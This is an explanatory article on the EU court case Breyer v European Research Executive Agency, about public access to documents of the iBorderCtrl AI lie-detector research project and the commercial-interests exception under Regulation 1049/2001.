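# Breyer v European Research Executive Agency: the EU Court of Justice appeal over the iBorderCtrl documents (C-135/22 P)

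## The iBorderCtrl documents and the General Court's ruling of 2021

*Breyer v European Research Executive Agency* is a European Union court case about public access to the documents of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that tested an AI "lie detector" for travellers. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who sat in the European Parliament when the courts ruled, asked for the documents in 2018. The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages EU research grants, refused most of them to protect the commercial interests of the project's participants. On 15 December 2021, the General Court, the lower court that hears challenges to EU agencies' decisions, ruled partly in Breyer's favour (case T-158/19). He appealed for the rest to the Court of Justice, which considers only points of law in such appeals. It dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 (case C-135/22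 P).

### The project

The EU General Court traced the dispute to 19 April 2016 in its judgment, *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021). On that day, REA signed a grant agreement with the consortium of companies, universities and public bodies that carried out iBorderCtrl over 36 months from 1 September 2016. The money came from Horizon 2020, the EU research funding programme for 2014 to 2020. The grant was about €4.5 million, according to both Patrick Breyer's briefing on the lawsuit, *iBorderCtrl*, and a statement by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, *EU*.

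As Breyer describes it, people planning to enter the EU would sit at home in front of a webcam and answer standard questions, and software would judge from their facial expressions and behaviour whether they were telling the truth. This "Automatic Deception Detection System" was one of seven components, alongside tools for checking travel documents, matching faces and assessing risk. REA argued in court that the project only tested technologies and did not set out to build a working system for real users.

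The grant agreement required the consortium to give REA a series of numbered reports and other outputs, called deliverables (D1.1, for example). Some were technical. Others dealt with the ethics and legality of the system, and these drew most of the public interest because independent scientists doubt that anyone can detect lies from fleeting facial expressions.

### How an access request works

EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents held by EU institutions, subject to listed exceptions. It covers documents an institution has received as well as those it has written, so it applies to a consortium's report once REA holds it. Applicants do not have to say why they want a document.

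The procedure has two administrative stages. The applicant files an initial application, and the institution has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, the applicant can file a confirmatory application, which asks it to reconsider. The institution has another 15 working days to answer this, and can extend the deadline by 15 more. An applicant who is still dissatisfied can sue in the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

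Article 4 of the regulation lists the grounds for refusing access. The relevant ground here is the commercial interests exception in Article 4(2). Institutions must refuse access to a document if releasing it would harm the business interests of a person or company, among them their intellectual property, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure".

Because the exceptions limit a general right of access, the courts read them narrowly. Much information about a company falls outside the exception for commercial interests. The institution has to identify something commercially sensitive, such as business strategy, commercial relationships, working methods or material that reveals the company's expertise. For each document, it first checks whether the exception covers this kind of content, and then whether release would concretely and actually harm the protected interest, with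 a real rather than hypothetical risk. If so, it checks whether the problem affects the whole document or only some passages. If only some passages are affected, the institution must grant partial access by blacking them out and releasing the rest.

### From the request to the judgment

On 5 November 2018, Breyer asked the European Commission for fifteen named deliverables and, in a single further sentence, for all documents concerning the project's authorisation. He sent the request, titled *iborderctrl-Forschungsprojekt (Horizon 2020)*, through the public website AskTheEU.org. The Commission passed it to REA, which replied on 23 November that one deliverable was already public. REA released part of another and refused access to the other deliverables on grounds of privacy and commercial interests.

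Breyer filed a confirmatory application three days later. He accepted that REA could black out the names of individuals, which mostly settled the privacy question. REA extended its deadline, saying it had to consult the third parties who had written the documents, and gave its final decision on 17 January 2019. It released redacted versions of three deliverables and refused eleven outright. It gave only commercial reasons, arguing that disclosure could let competitors anticipate the consortium members' strategies in tenders or copy their know-how, discourage investors, and harm the members' reputations.

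On 15 March 2019 Breyer sued to have that decision annulled. He formally named the Commission as defendant, but the General Court later treated the action as one against REA. In November 2020 the judges ordered REA to hand over the confidential versions of the disputed documents, which let them check REA's descriptions against the texts. Breyer was not allowed to see these versions. The hearing took place on 5 February 2021 and judgment followed on 15 December.

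### The request REA did not answer

Breyer's clearest success concerned his request for documents on the project's authorisation. REA had never ruled on that request, and neither its first answer nor its final decision mentioned the documents.

REA argued that Breyer had not mentioned these documents again in his confirmatory application, so it could assume he had dropped them, and that he could still file a new request. The General Court rejected both arguments. It held that an institution must examine the whole request at both the initial and confirmatory stages. Breyer had expressly presented his confirmatory application as a follow-up to the initial one, and nothing in it suggested that he had dropped any part of his request. He did not have to complain about REA's silence, because REA had made no initial decision on these documents and the confirmatory stage had therefore never begun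 for them. The court also held that failing to decide on a request is different from refusing it, and that the option of filing a new request does not remedy that failure.

The court annulled REA's decision on this point. REA then had to decide whether to give Breyer the authorisation documents, and it could still rely on any exception in Article 4.

### What a "confidential" label is worth

REA argued that outsiders could not have deliverables marked as confidential in an annex to the grant agreement, which covered all but two of the fifteen requested. This argument would have made most of the document-by-document work unnecessary. It relied on Regulation 1290/2013, which lays down the rules for taking part in Horizon 2020 and for publishing results, and which requires confidential treatment of information that participants hand over as confidential. Article 36.1 of the grant agreement applied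 that duty for the life of the project and four years afterwards. REA also argued that researchers would avoid EU projects if outsiders could obtain such documents.

Breyer took the opposite line. Only Regulation 1049/2001 counted, in his view, since the grant agreement itself lifts confidentiality where EU law requires disclosure.

The General Court accepted neither position. It held that neither regulation takes priority over the other, so REA must apply both in a way that leaves each some effect. The label is "an indication that the content of those documents is sensitive", according to the English summary published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the institution that includes both courts. REA was therefore right to take it into account. But the label cannot justify a refusal on its own, and REA must still read each document and decide whether the exception covers all, part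 or none of it. The court also considered the worry about frightened researchers unfounded, because a careful examination of each request already protects their legitimate interests.

EU courts sometimes let an institution presume that disclosing a whole category of documents would do harm, without examining each one. REA in effect argued for such a presumption. The General Court replied that presumptions are optional and that REA, by its own account, had examined these documents individually. The court therefore left open whether a presumption could ever apply to confidential Horizon 2020 papers.

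### Sorting an ethics report

Three of the refused deliverables dealt with ethics and law: D1.1, the ethics adviser's first report; D1.2, on profiling and the risk of stigmatising people; and D2.3, a legal and ethical review across the EU. REA had withheld all three in full. The EU General Court's *Sitzungsbericht* (2020), its summary of the case for the hearing, records Breyer's objection that the ethical risks of a technology, which D1.2 covered, are not in themselves a trade secret.

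The General Court agreed with Breyer about the passages on questions that would arise whatever system the consortium had designed, but not about those on how the consortium had handled these questions in iBorderCtrl.

In D1.2, for example, REA has to release any passage on what data protection law requires of border authorities that profile travellers automatically. That question exists with or without iBorderCtrl, the answer rests on public sources, and a competitor who reads it learns nothing about the consortium's product. REA also has to release descriptions of EU border policy, summaries of international, EU and national law, and general discussion of "automatic deception detection" or automated risk assessment.

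D1.2 analyses false positives and false negatives in the project's own tools. A false positive is an honest traveller whom the software marks as a liar. This analysis, the project's method for dealing with profiling and stigmatisation, and its first list of risks and safeguards all draw on components and methods that the consortium developed. REA may withhold this material because a competitor could use it to work out the underlying know-how.

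REA made two further arguments for keeping the general passages secret. The first was that compiling the legal material in D2.3 was intellectual work with a value of its own. The court accepted that a compilation of public information can have commercial value, but only if the work leads to something like new scientific conclusions or an innovative strategy that gives the company an edge, which REA had not shown. Its second argument was that publishing ethical concerns could damage the members' reputations. The judges said REA had not explained this, and added that anyone who knew the project's published aims could already tell that it raised ethical and legal concerns.

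Readers of the released version can learn which legal and ethical problems lie detectors raise in general, but the agency can withhold what the consortium thought about the error rates and fairness of its own lie detector. The rule is a logical reading of an exception that protects know-how, but it tends to remove the pages that a critic of the project would read first.

### The other deliverables

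The judges applied similar reasoning to the other papers, with mixed results.

| Documents | REA's decision, January 2019 | General Court, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of the project | No decision | Annulled: REA must decide |
| D1.1, D1.2, D2.3 (ethics and law) | Refused | REA must release the general passages |
| D1.3 (appointment of the ethics adviser) | Refused | Refusal annulled, personal data aside |
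| D2.1 (requirements analysis) | Refused | REA must release national border procedures and the survey of existing technology |
| D2.2 (system architecture) | Refused | REA must release general material taken over from D2.1 and D2.3, or similar to it |
| D3.1 (data collection devices) | Redacted version | REA must also release neutral descriptions of products on the market |
| D7.3, D7.8 (communication plans) | Redacted versions | REA must also release promotion aimed at anyone other than possible business partners |
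| D7.6 (yearly communication report) | Already public | Not in dispute |
| D8.1, D8.3, D8.4, D8.5, D8.7 (quality plan, progress and annual reports) | Refused | Refusal upheld in full |

Because the General Court had ordered REA to produce the originals, it could check REA's descriptions against them. REA's decision described D1.3 as containing ethical and legal assessments of the project's tools, but the judges found the ethics adviser's curriculum vitae and a letter accepting the job. REA then argued that disclosure would harm the adviser's independence and business interests, although in its decision it had referred only to the consortium members. REA also maintained that the blacked-out parts of D3.1 described technologies used in the project, but some described products that anyone could buy.

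Breyer did not get even partial access to the five management and progress reports. They set out how the members divided the work, measured quality and handled risks, and referred throughout to the techniques under development. The court treated every part of them as know-how. It had separated general passages from specific ones in D1.2, but found nothing to separate in these reports.

Selecting the passages that can be released is not the judges' job, so the General Court left REA to do it again, guided by the judgment. REA had withheld too much in the consortium's favour the first time.

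For everything that the exception did cover, the General Court found that Breyer had not shown an overriding public interest in disclosure.

### The costs order

Before the judgment came out, Breyer obtained a full version of D7.3, one of the communication plans that REA had released with redactions, and published it on his website. In March 2021 he also sent it to the court.

The judges held that Breyer could still seek annulment of the redactions, because REA itself had never released the text and his conduct had no bearing on whether REA's decision was lawful. They did take his conduct into account when dividing the costs. In their view, he had bypassed the legal procedure and had not waited for the outcome of his own case. His submission was also irrelevant to the dispute, yet REA had to write observations in reply. The court ordered him to pay the costs of both the submission and the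 reply. Apart from that, REA bore its own costs and half of Breyer's, and he bore the other half.

If Breyer had waited, he would probably have lawfully received much of what he published early. According to him, the hidden passages included plans to approach members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities to encourage the legal reforms that the technology would need. The General Court later held that promotion aimed at people other than potential business partners was not commercially sensitive.

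### What came out and what stayed redacted

After the judgment, REA released a large number of documents, some in full and many with considerable redactions. Breyer put them online in September 2023. In his press release, *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, he says they prove that everyone involved knew using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. That claim goes well beyond the judgment, in which the General Court noted only that the project raised concerns of this kind.

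Patrick Breyer also lists what remains secret, and his list closely follows the judgment. It includes the assessment of iBorderCtrl's own legal and ethical implications, its false positives and false negatives, and the safeguards against stigmatisation. It also includes the technical requirements, the details of the seven components, the process for collecting personal data, the quality plan, and all four progress and annual reports. Breyer appealed on 25 February 2022. He no longer disputed that the commercial interests exception covered this material, but argued that the public interest in reading it outweighed the exception.

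## The arguments on appeal and the Court of Justice's answers

The appeal was narrower than Breyer's original case and concerned whether an overriding public interest required REA to release passages that he now accepted were commercially sensitive. He asked the Court of Justice to set aside the General Court's judgment, annul REA's decision of January 2019 in full and order REA to pay the costs. If he had won, REA would have had to take a new decision in line with the ruling, so he would not have received the documents directly from the Court's judgment.

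Breyer mainly argued that the public's interest in seeing how public money is used to develop AI for border authorities outweighs private commercial interests. He said this interest begins at the research stage, and that the Horizon 2020 dissemination rules, which require participants to publish project results within limits, cannot satisfy it.

Before the General Court, Breyer had also argued that the commercial interests carried little weight. He said that much of the information was already public and that the project seemed to combine existing technologies rather than invent new ones. He added that patents and copyright would still protect the components and the code after release, even if some members lost profits. De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary of the 2023 judgment, lists none of this among Breyer's arguments on appeal. The Court of Justice had to decide only whether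 the General Court had made a legal error in weighing the two sides.

### REA's case for confidentiality

REA set out most of its defence in writing, and the EU General Court summarised that defence in December 2020 for the hearing. REA's commercial argument is strongest for the progress reports, which record the technical results and the resources each partner used. REA argued that a competitor who read them could skip steps that had proved useless, estimate the investment needed, and develop a comparable technology faster and more cheaply.

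REA replied to the point about patents that some results have no such protection. It added that owners of existing rights would have to watch for infringements and go to court over them, and that even a valid right does not stop another company from selling a comparable product. Under Horizon 2020 law, results belong to the participant that produced them, so in REA's view public funding does not cancel the participants' commercial interests. REA was also concerned about the reputations of the members, their partners and individuals connected with the work.

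The other part of REA's defence was that research differs from deployment. Breyer had cited a recommendation by the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights that authorities should publish human rights impact assessments before they use AI. REA replied that the recommendation was not binding, and did not apply where a public body merely funds a project and no member state buys, develops or uses the system. Before REA selected the project, experts had assessed its value and any ethical questions under rules adopted by the EU legislature, so REA rejected the charge that the funding decision lacked democratic legitimacy. It also said it did not have to check whether scientists accepted the project's methods.

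Patrick Breyer quotes REA's lawyer as saying at the hearing on 5 February 2021 that "Democratic control of research funding is not necessary", on the grounds that research and development was not yet about using the technology. Breyer was REA's opponent in the case, and the quotation is probably a translation, since the case was in German. He also says REA argued that EU research funding deliberately avoids an open access approach to protect companies' competitive advantages, and that public comments taken out of context could put those responsible under pressure and endanger the completion and marketing of the technology. He does not make clear whether REA's lawyers made these two arguments orally.

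REA's two arguments are compatible, because know-how can have commercial value long before there is a product to sell. But in making both, REA treats the project as close to the market when the companies' interests are at stake and as far from any real use when the public asks about its effects.

### The test for an overriding public interest

An applicant's reasons do not matter when they request a document, but they become decisive once the institution shows that the commercial interests exception covers a passage. The EU General Court explained in its 2021 judgment that the applicant must then establish an overriding public interest by pointing to concrete circumstances.

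The institution must weigh the harm to the protected interest against the benefits of openness, such as better public participation in decisions and a more accountable administration. Transparency itself can be the overriding interest, so the applicant does not have to identify a separate one. But the applicant cannot rely on general considerations and must show that transparency matters especially in the particular situation, enough to outweigh the reasons for secrecy. The General Court took this standard from the Court of Justice's earlier rulings in *LPN and Finland v Commission* (2013) and *ClientEarth v Commission* (2015). It added that transparency carries less weight for administrative files, such as these grant documents, than for law-making.

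### Whether public funding is enough

Breyer argued that the public should have access to the results of research it has paid for, and the EU had paid for all of iBorderCtrl. In his view, that public included competitors, because competition would give the EU better technology if it decided to buy any. He also argued that there was a budgetary interest in not spending public money on technology that border authorities could not lawfully use.

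The General Court agreed that the public has an interest in the results of EU-funded projects, but held that the legislature had already provided for it through the dissemination rules. By De Bandt's account, the Court of Justice similarly accepted that EU funding for a new technology can reveal a genuine public interest in access to the documents, but considered this too general a ground to establish that the interest must prevail over the reasons for refusing access.

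This is the weakest of Breyer's arguments when taken alone. It would apply equally to a fully funded project on battery chemistry, and if it succeeded, the commercial interests exception would protect little of such research. Under Horizon 2020 law, participants are plainly meant to keep some of the commercial value of what they produce. Breyer needed to show what made this project different, and he tried to do so with his other arguments.

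### Scientific, media and democratic interest

Breyer argued that research results deserve to be called scientific only if others can discuss, criticise, test and reproduce them. Scientists dispute whether software can detect lies from a face, and he objected to leaving the question to researchers who stood to gain from the technology's use. He said that the only published scientific assessments came from Manchester Metropolitan University, a member of the consortium, and that the university's scientists had patented the technology and were selling it through a company called Silent Talker Ltd.

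Breyer cited the large number of reports about the project as evidence of the media interest. In a press release on the appeal, *Breyer appeals court ruling on secretive EU AI „video lie detector“ research*, he added that the secrecy "fundamentally disrespects the role of the media and science as independent watchdogs". The democratic interest concerned legislation, since border authorities could not use the system without a new legal basis and politicians would eventually have to decide whether to create one. He argued that if only REA could read the research, it could help prepare legislative proposals whose full background remained hidden from the public and from the institutions that vote on them.

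The General Court accepted that these interests exist, but found that the Horizon 2020 rules and the grant agreement already served them. The participants must disseminate their results by suitable means, including scientific publications, subject to limits that protect intellectual property, security and other legitimate interests. Anyone must be able to read the peer-reviewed publications free of charge. With their periodic reports, the participants must also submit summaries of the results to REA for publication. The court held that Breyer had not shown that this system failed to meet the scientific, media and public interest.

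The same passage of the judgment under appeal also relied on rules that let EU bodies and member states request information about the results. The Court of Justice found that this was an error. As De Bandt explains, those rules cover information relevant to public policy, and the bodies that receive it must keep it confidential. A national interior ministry, for instance, could use them to learn about the lie detector but could not pass what it learned to a newspaper. Regulation 1049/2001 gives access to the public. Because the two kinds of access serve different people and purposes, one cannot replace the other.

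The Court of Justice left the rest of the General Court's reasoning on this point in place, so the dissemination rules still counted against Breyer. These rules are of limited use to a critic because the consortium writes both the publications and the summaries, and the commercial interests that justify withholding a deliverable also limit what the members have to publish. A reader may therefore learn what the consortium concluded without seeing enough to check it. Breyer made this objection in general terms, but the General Court wanted him to demonstrate it.

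### The duty to respect fundamental rights

Breyer also relied on the project's possible effects on fundamental rights. A false result could cast suspicion on an honest traveller, and the software might make more errors with some groups than with others. He argued that outsiders could not judge its reliability or rule out discrimination without access to the relevant data.

REA replied in its decision that the project had taken fundamental rights into account. The General Court gave the same answer in more detail, saying that the Horizon 2020 rules and the grant agreement oblige participants to respect fundamental rights and the Commission to check that they do. It added that legal and ethical assessments, reviewed by an independent ethics adviser, were compulsory stages of iBorderCtrl.

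The Court of Justice rejected this reasoning too. A duty to respect fundamental rights does not create a presumption that nobody has infringed them, according to De Bandt, and it does not rule out an overriding public interest. It therefore cannot justify refusing documents to someone who wants to check whether the participants and the EU institutions have met their obligations.

This is the more important of the two errors. The General Court treated the ethical and legal assessments as a safeguard, but in the same judgment it allowed REA to withhold the project-specific parts of the deliverables on those assessments (D1.1, D1.2 and D2.3). The public therefore could not see the pages that would show how well the safeguard worked. The Court of Justice's objection addresses this problem, but it did not lead to the release of any of those pages.

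### Whether access can wait for the results

Breyer argued that the public interest arises when the research starts, and that the authorities cannot put it off until the project has ended. He wanted the public to debate, among other things, whether the EU should pay for such technology at all.

The General Court agreed with Breyer that the public has an interest in an informed, democratic debate on whether surveillance technologies like these are desirable and should receive public money, and said that this interest needs proper protection. But iBorderCtrl was still only a research project, and the court considered that people could hold this debate using the results published under the dissemination rules.

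The Court of Justice left that conclusion in place. According to ARTICLE 19, which supported Breyer and criticised the outcome, the Court considered access to the results sufficient because iBorderCtrl was a research project, and did not require access to the research process.

This reasoning is defensible for a debate about deployment. A parliament deciding whether to allow lie detectors at the border would decide after the tests, and could in principle read the results. The reasoning works less well for a debate about funding, because the EU has already spent the money by the time the results appear. Results from one project can still inform the decision to fund the next, but only if they contain the information needed for that debate.

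In reply to two parliamentary questions from Breyer, the EU's home affairs commissioner acknowledged that the project had not evaluated the software's error rate, whether that rate was higher for some groups, or what share of the people tested the software classed as possible liars. A legislator would probably ask for these figures first. The withheld documents are unlikely to contain figures that nobody worked out, which limits what Breyer could have gained by winning. But the documents could still have shown how the consortium thought about false positives and what it planned to do about them.

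### Why the appeal failed despite the errors

The Court of Justice found that both of the General Court's errors were in reasoning given only for completeness. When a court gives several reasons for a conclusion and one of them is sufficient, an error in the others does not overturn the decision.

The General Court's findings on the dissemination rules were sufficient to settle the question of scientific and media interest, even without the access rights of EU bodies and member states. It had found that those rules served the public and that Breyer had not shown otherwise.

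De Bandt does not say in the summary which reason remained on fundamental rights. It was probably the one immediately after the mistaken passage in the General Court's judgment. There the judges noted that iBorderCtrl only tested technologies, and that Breyer did not claim it had violated the rights of the pilot test participants. They said his concern was really about possible future use, and that publication of the results would meet it. This fits ARTICLE 19's report that the research stage was decisive.

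The General Court had not marked either passage as an additional reason. It presented dissemination and institutional access as two parts of one balanced system, and treated the duty to respect rights and the research stage in the same way. The Court of Justice's classification of the passages as additional is convincing for institutional access, because the General Court based its conclusion on Breyer's failure to show that dissemination was inadequate. It is less convincing for fundamental rights. The Court of Justice recognised an interest in checking whether participants had met their obligations during the project, and an argument about future deployment does not address that interest. The remark that Breyer had alleged no violation in the pilots does not fully address it either, since people may need the documents to find out whether there was one.

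The Court of Justice required specific reasons in all four of its answers. ARTICLE 19 quotes it as holding that Breyer's "general considerations" did not establish that the need for transparency was "particularly pressing". Breyer had cited six public interests and argued that together they outweighed the commercial ones. The General Court had considered them separately and together, and found them insufficient either way. De Bandt observes that the EU courts had repeatedly been reluctant to recognise an overriding public interest where an exception applied.

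### Arguing about unseen documents

This standard puts an applicant who has not read the documents at a disadvantage. On commercial sensitivity, the judges compensated by reading the confidential versions themselves. In their discussion of the public interest, they assessed the arguments Breyer had made, which could not cover pages he had never seen, and did not consider what any particular withheld page would add to public knowledge.

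An outsider can still meet this standard by showing that a consortium's publications leave open a question of public importance and naming the deliverable that probably addresses it. Breyer came close to this at first instance. He singled out documents with a strong public interest but only a weak link to trade secrets, including the ethical and legal assessments. He also said that outsiders could not verify or refute the pilot test results from the published information, but he called this obvious and did not go through the publications to prove it.

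The timing made such proof difficult. REA took its decision in January 2019, and the project was due to run until the end of August. EU courts normally judge a decision on the facts at the time it was taken, so Breyer had to show that the dissemination of results would be inadequate using facts from before most of it had happened. More than two years after the project was due to end, the General Court still said that publication of the results would satisfy the public interest.

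A new request would avoid this difficulty. The General Court noted that anyone who has been refused access can apply again, and that the institution must then examine whether the refusal is still justified given any change in the law or the facts. Once a project has ended, an applicant can point to what the consortium published and what it left out. On the original schedule, the confidentiality period in the iBorderCtrl grant agreement expired at the end of August 2023, about a week before the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. REA could still invoke the commercial interests exception against a new request, but it would have to show that disclosure would harm the companies now.

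## What the judgment means for access to publicly funded AI research

Patrick Breyer lost his appeal but presented the judgment as a gain for later requesters. In his press release, he attributes three principles to the Court of Justice: agencies can withhold only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project, results are not trade secrets as such, and the public can obtain documents even while a project is running. De Bandt more cautiously calls the judgment "a first step" towards recognising an overriding public interest. The trade press reported it simply as a defeat, for example in Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret*.

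Digital rights groups described the two rulings differently. EDRi headlined its article on the 2021 ruling *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, while ARTICLE 19 wrote in its statement on the appeal that the court "denies full transparency". Both descriptions fit, since Breyer won part of his case in 2021 and nothing more in 2023.

### Where Breyer's three principles come from

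All three principles go back to the General Court's ruling of 2021, and each gives a requester less than Breyer's wording suggests.

The limit to "tools and technologies" reflects how the General Court separated general passages from those that revealed the consortium's own work. By 2023 Breyer no longer disputed the scope of the exception, so the Court of Justice did not have to rule on it. His wording also leaves out much of what REA could withhold. The General Court let REA withhold a quality plan, a progress report and marketing aimed at possible business partners, which are not tools or technologies in the ordinary sense.

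It also makes little difference whether a university did the work. Breyer argued that the scientific institutions and universities in the consortium had, on the face of it, no commercial interests. The EU General Court disagreed because such bodies can also pursue commercial activities. Universities take part in many publicly funded AI projects, so an agency can use the same reasoning for many projects other than iBorderCtrl.

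Results are not trade secrets as such, but the General Court stated this principle while rejecting one of Breyer's arguments. Horizon 2020 law defines results as any data, knowledge or information that a project generates, whether or not intellectual property law can protect it. Because the participants own these results, the General Court concluded that they can have legitimate commercial interests in them, and that the exception can cover those interests. An agency therefore can neither refuse a document nor be required to release it merely because it contains results.

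A requester can obtain the general passages of a deliverable while a project is still running, but will struggle to obtain the project's self-assessment. REA refused Breyer's request about seven months before iBorderCtrl was due to end, and the General Court still annulled part of the refusal. But the court also held that a document's date has no bearing on whether it is commercially sensitive, and so rejected Breyer's argument that papers from the start of a project cannot contain trade secrets. When the courts considered the public interest, it counted against him that iBorderCtrl was still research.

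### What the Court of Justice added in 2023

De Bandt's "first step" is better supported, because it concerns the question the Court of Justice decided. The Court accepted that EU funding can reveal a genuine public interest in access, and it corrected the General Court on fundamental rights.

The correction on fundamental rights is the more useful of the two. Almost every EU research project operates under legal and ethical obligations. Before the judgment, an agency could cite those obligations as a reason why outsiders did not need to check the research, but it now needs a better reason to refuse access. Still, the Court did not find that the interest in checking outweighed the companies' interests in this case, and it did not say what evidence would have been enough.

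Nobody disputed on appeal that research can be commercially sensitive. Breyer argued that the public should see it anyway. Biometric Update was right about who won, but its headline misses this legal point.

For the iBorderCtrl documents themselves, the plain reading is the correct one, because the project-specific assessments stayed secret.

### How REA limits large requests

Later applicants have run into an obstacle that Breyer did not face. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation that studies automated decision-making, spent about a year and a half asking REA for unpublished deliverables from border security projects. It described the outcome in *An Offer You Can't Refuse* (2024).

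AlgorithmWatch's request about a project called NESTOR covered 88 documents, 40 of them labelled non-public. REA said the documents ran from 10 to around 380 pages each. When a request covers a very large number of documents, Regulation 1049/2001 allows an institution to confer with the applicant to find a "fair solution". REA proposed limiting the request to ten documents at most, and said it would narrow the request itself if AlgorithmWatch did not agree within three working days.

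AlgorithmWatch says this left it no chance of obtaining the other 78 documents. The practical loss may have been smaller, because 48 of the documents were not labelled non-public. But even if all ten documents it could seek had been non-public, it could not have obtained the other 30 non-public ones.

AlgorithmWatch also sent separate requests about three ongoing projects, EURMARS, iMARS and FLEXI-cross. It asked for the deliverables produced so far and an explanation of why some that the projects' schedules listed as public had not been published. The three requests covered 20 documents. REA combined them and applied the rule on very large requests, which AlgorithmWatch estimated left about three deliverables per project. REA said that it groups requests from the same applicant, that requests had increased notably in recent months, and that its staff were overburdened.

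REA has some legal basis for grouping requests. In 2010 the General Court held, in a case brought by the airline Ryanair, that applicants cannot get round the rule on large requests by splitting one application into several. The Commission's home affairs department cites that ruling in a standard letter to applicants, included in the correspondence in *Information about NESTOR ANDROMEDA and ROBORDER trials in Greece* (Mathioudaki, 2025). But requests about three different projects do not look like one application that has been split up. Nor is 20 obviously a very large number, since REA dealt with fifteen named deliverables for Breyer without imposing a cap.

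The workload is real, though, and comes partly from the duty that won Breyer his partial victory in the 2021 ruling. A "confidential" label cannot justify a refusal on its own, so REA has to read each document, consult the companies that wrote it and decide which passages to black out. This gives the agency a reason to accept fewer documents at a time.

Other EU bodies set limits of this kind too. According to the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*, an online list of complaints about EU institutions, the EU's diplomatic service limited one applicant to 50 pages. The applicant objected, but in September 2025 the Ombudsman saw no reason to inquire further, because the service had meanwhile started work on a new, wider request. Applying in instalments may therefore work, but it takes longer.

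### Complaints to the Ombudsman

An applicant who cannot afford a court case can complain to the European Ombudsman, whose staff can inspect the withheld documents. Several people or organisations have complained about REA in this way. On 26 January 2026 the Ombudsman listed three inquiries. One concerns REA's refusal to release documents from several border security projects, and another concerns its refusal to release grant agreements signed under a border management call for proposals. The third concerns ROBorder, a project on border surveillance robots.

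The Ombudsman does not name the complainants. She had listed no decision on the border security projects or the grant agreements by 23 November 2026, ten months after the inquiries began.

Mathioudaki had asked for documents on ROBORDER in December 2025, but that request cannot have led to the inquiry. REA was still handling it on 26 January and later extended its deadline to 4 March, saying it had to consult third parties. The 2023 judgment might help with requests like this one. Mathioudaki wanted records of surveillance trials in Evros, the Greek region on the Turkish border, along with data protection impact assessments and analyses of whether the deployments were compatible with fundamental rights. An outsider would need these documents to check whether the participants had met their obligations.

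The Ombudsman has decided two comparable cases about other EU bodies. On 9 November 2026 she closed an inquiry into access to a grant agreement under Horizon Europe, the programme that followed Horizon 2020 (case 2039/2025/SF). The European Health and Digital Executive Agency at first refused to release any of the agreement, citing personal data and the consortium's commercial interests. It released most of the text after the applicant asked it to reconsider. The Ombudsman's team compared the redactions with the original and found them reasonable, except for the redaction of some beneficiary identification codes that were already public. She found no maladministration.

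In the other case, a journalist asked the Commission in July 2025 about a university's expenses in MURAB, a Horizon 2020 project on diagnosing breast cancer and muscle disease. The project had ended in June 2020 after receiving almost €4 million from the EU, according to the European Ombudsman. The Commission refused access to all ten documents to protect the university's commercial interests, then failed to answer the request for review. It granted wide partial access only in May 2026, after the Ombudsman intervened.

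Both bodies first refused access completely and later released most of the material, which suggests that the first refusals were too broad. If REA withheld its border management grant agreements entirely, it will have to explain why it can release so much less of them than the health agency released of its agreement. It may be able to do so, since a border project can raise security concerns that a health project does not.

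The Ombudsman also found in July 2026 that the Commission had wrongly withheld environmental assessments that mining companies had submitted when applying for "strategic" status, according to ClientEarth (2026), the environmental law organisation that had complained. She was not convinced that the information was commercially sensitive. The case closely resembles iBorderCtrl, where companies also assessed the harm that their own project might do. But EU law gives especially strong rights of access to environmental information, so a requester cannot assume that the same approach will apply to an AI project's ethics report.

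The European Ombudsman can only recommend that an institution release a document. In a case about the EU's dealings with Hungary, which she closed in April 2026, the Commission kept refusing access after she had found maladministration, and she could only repeat the finding.

### Later rulings on commercial interests

On 5 March 2024, six months after Breyer lost, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest under Article 4(2) in another case (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for harmonised standards on toy safety, which are technical specifications that manufacturers can follow to show that their toys comply with EU law. The Court ruled that the Commission should have released them. According to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU, 5 March 2024* (2024), the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects,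 so the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance required their disclosure.

The ruling shows that a requester can win on this ground, but it does little to help cases like Breyer's. The Court relied on principles as general as any that Breyer invoked, but they were decisive because the documents formed part of the law, which people need to be able to read. The iBorderCtrl deliverables are not legally binding. The ruling may matter more for AI systems once they are on the market, because the EU's AI Act also relies on harmonised standards.

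A later case about vaccine data is closer to Breyer's. A member of the public asked the European Medicines Agency for three documents about the quality of BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, and the agency released them with redactions. The General Court upheld the redactions (case T-623/22), as the law firm ALTIUS explains in *EU General Court* (2026). The judges read the full versions and found that the redacted parts were highly technical test results that could save a competitor time and money.

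The applicant also failed to establish an overriding public interest. The General Court accepted that vaccine safety matters to the public, but said that the applicant had not shown how the partial release was inadequate. In its view, the agency had already released most of the relevant information and conclusions, and the few technical data still withheld were useful mainly to competitors. As in Breyer's case, the need for transparency had to be particularly pressing. An appeal was pending in March 2026 (case C-38/26 P).

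A requester can use the BioNTech reasoning to argue for a different result in an AI case. In BioNTech, the agency had released most of the conclusions and withheld technical test results. In iBorderCtrl, REA withheld the consortium's analysis of false positives and of the risk of stigmatising people. That analysis is useful to travellers and legislators as well as to competitors. The argument would be stronger if the published results did not cover those subjects at all.

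Applicants have had more success when they challenged the claim of commercial harm itself. In 2021, members of the European Parliament and private individuals asked for the Commission's contracts for COVID-19 vaccines, which covered more than a billion doses, and received redacted versions. In July 2024 the General Court annulled the refusals in part, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024). The Commission had not adequately explained how publishing, for instance, the contracts' definition of "wilful misconduct" or their terms on donating and reselling vaccines would harm companies, as Agence Europe's *European Commission criticised for insufficient publication of information on contracts* reported. The dispute then went to the Court of Justice, where Advocate General Rantos, who advises the judges, gave his view in *Opinion of Mr Rantos* (2026).

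In 2021, Breyer won wherever REA could not explain what a competitor would learn from a passage, and lost wherever he had to show that the public interest was stronger. Most requesters would do better to challenge the explanation of harm than to argue that the public interest outweighs it.

### Horizon Europe and the AI Act

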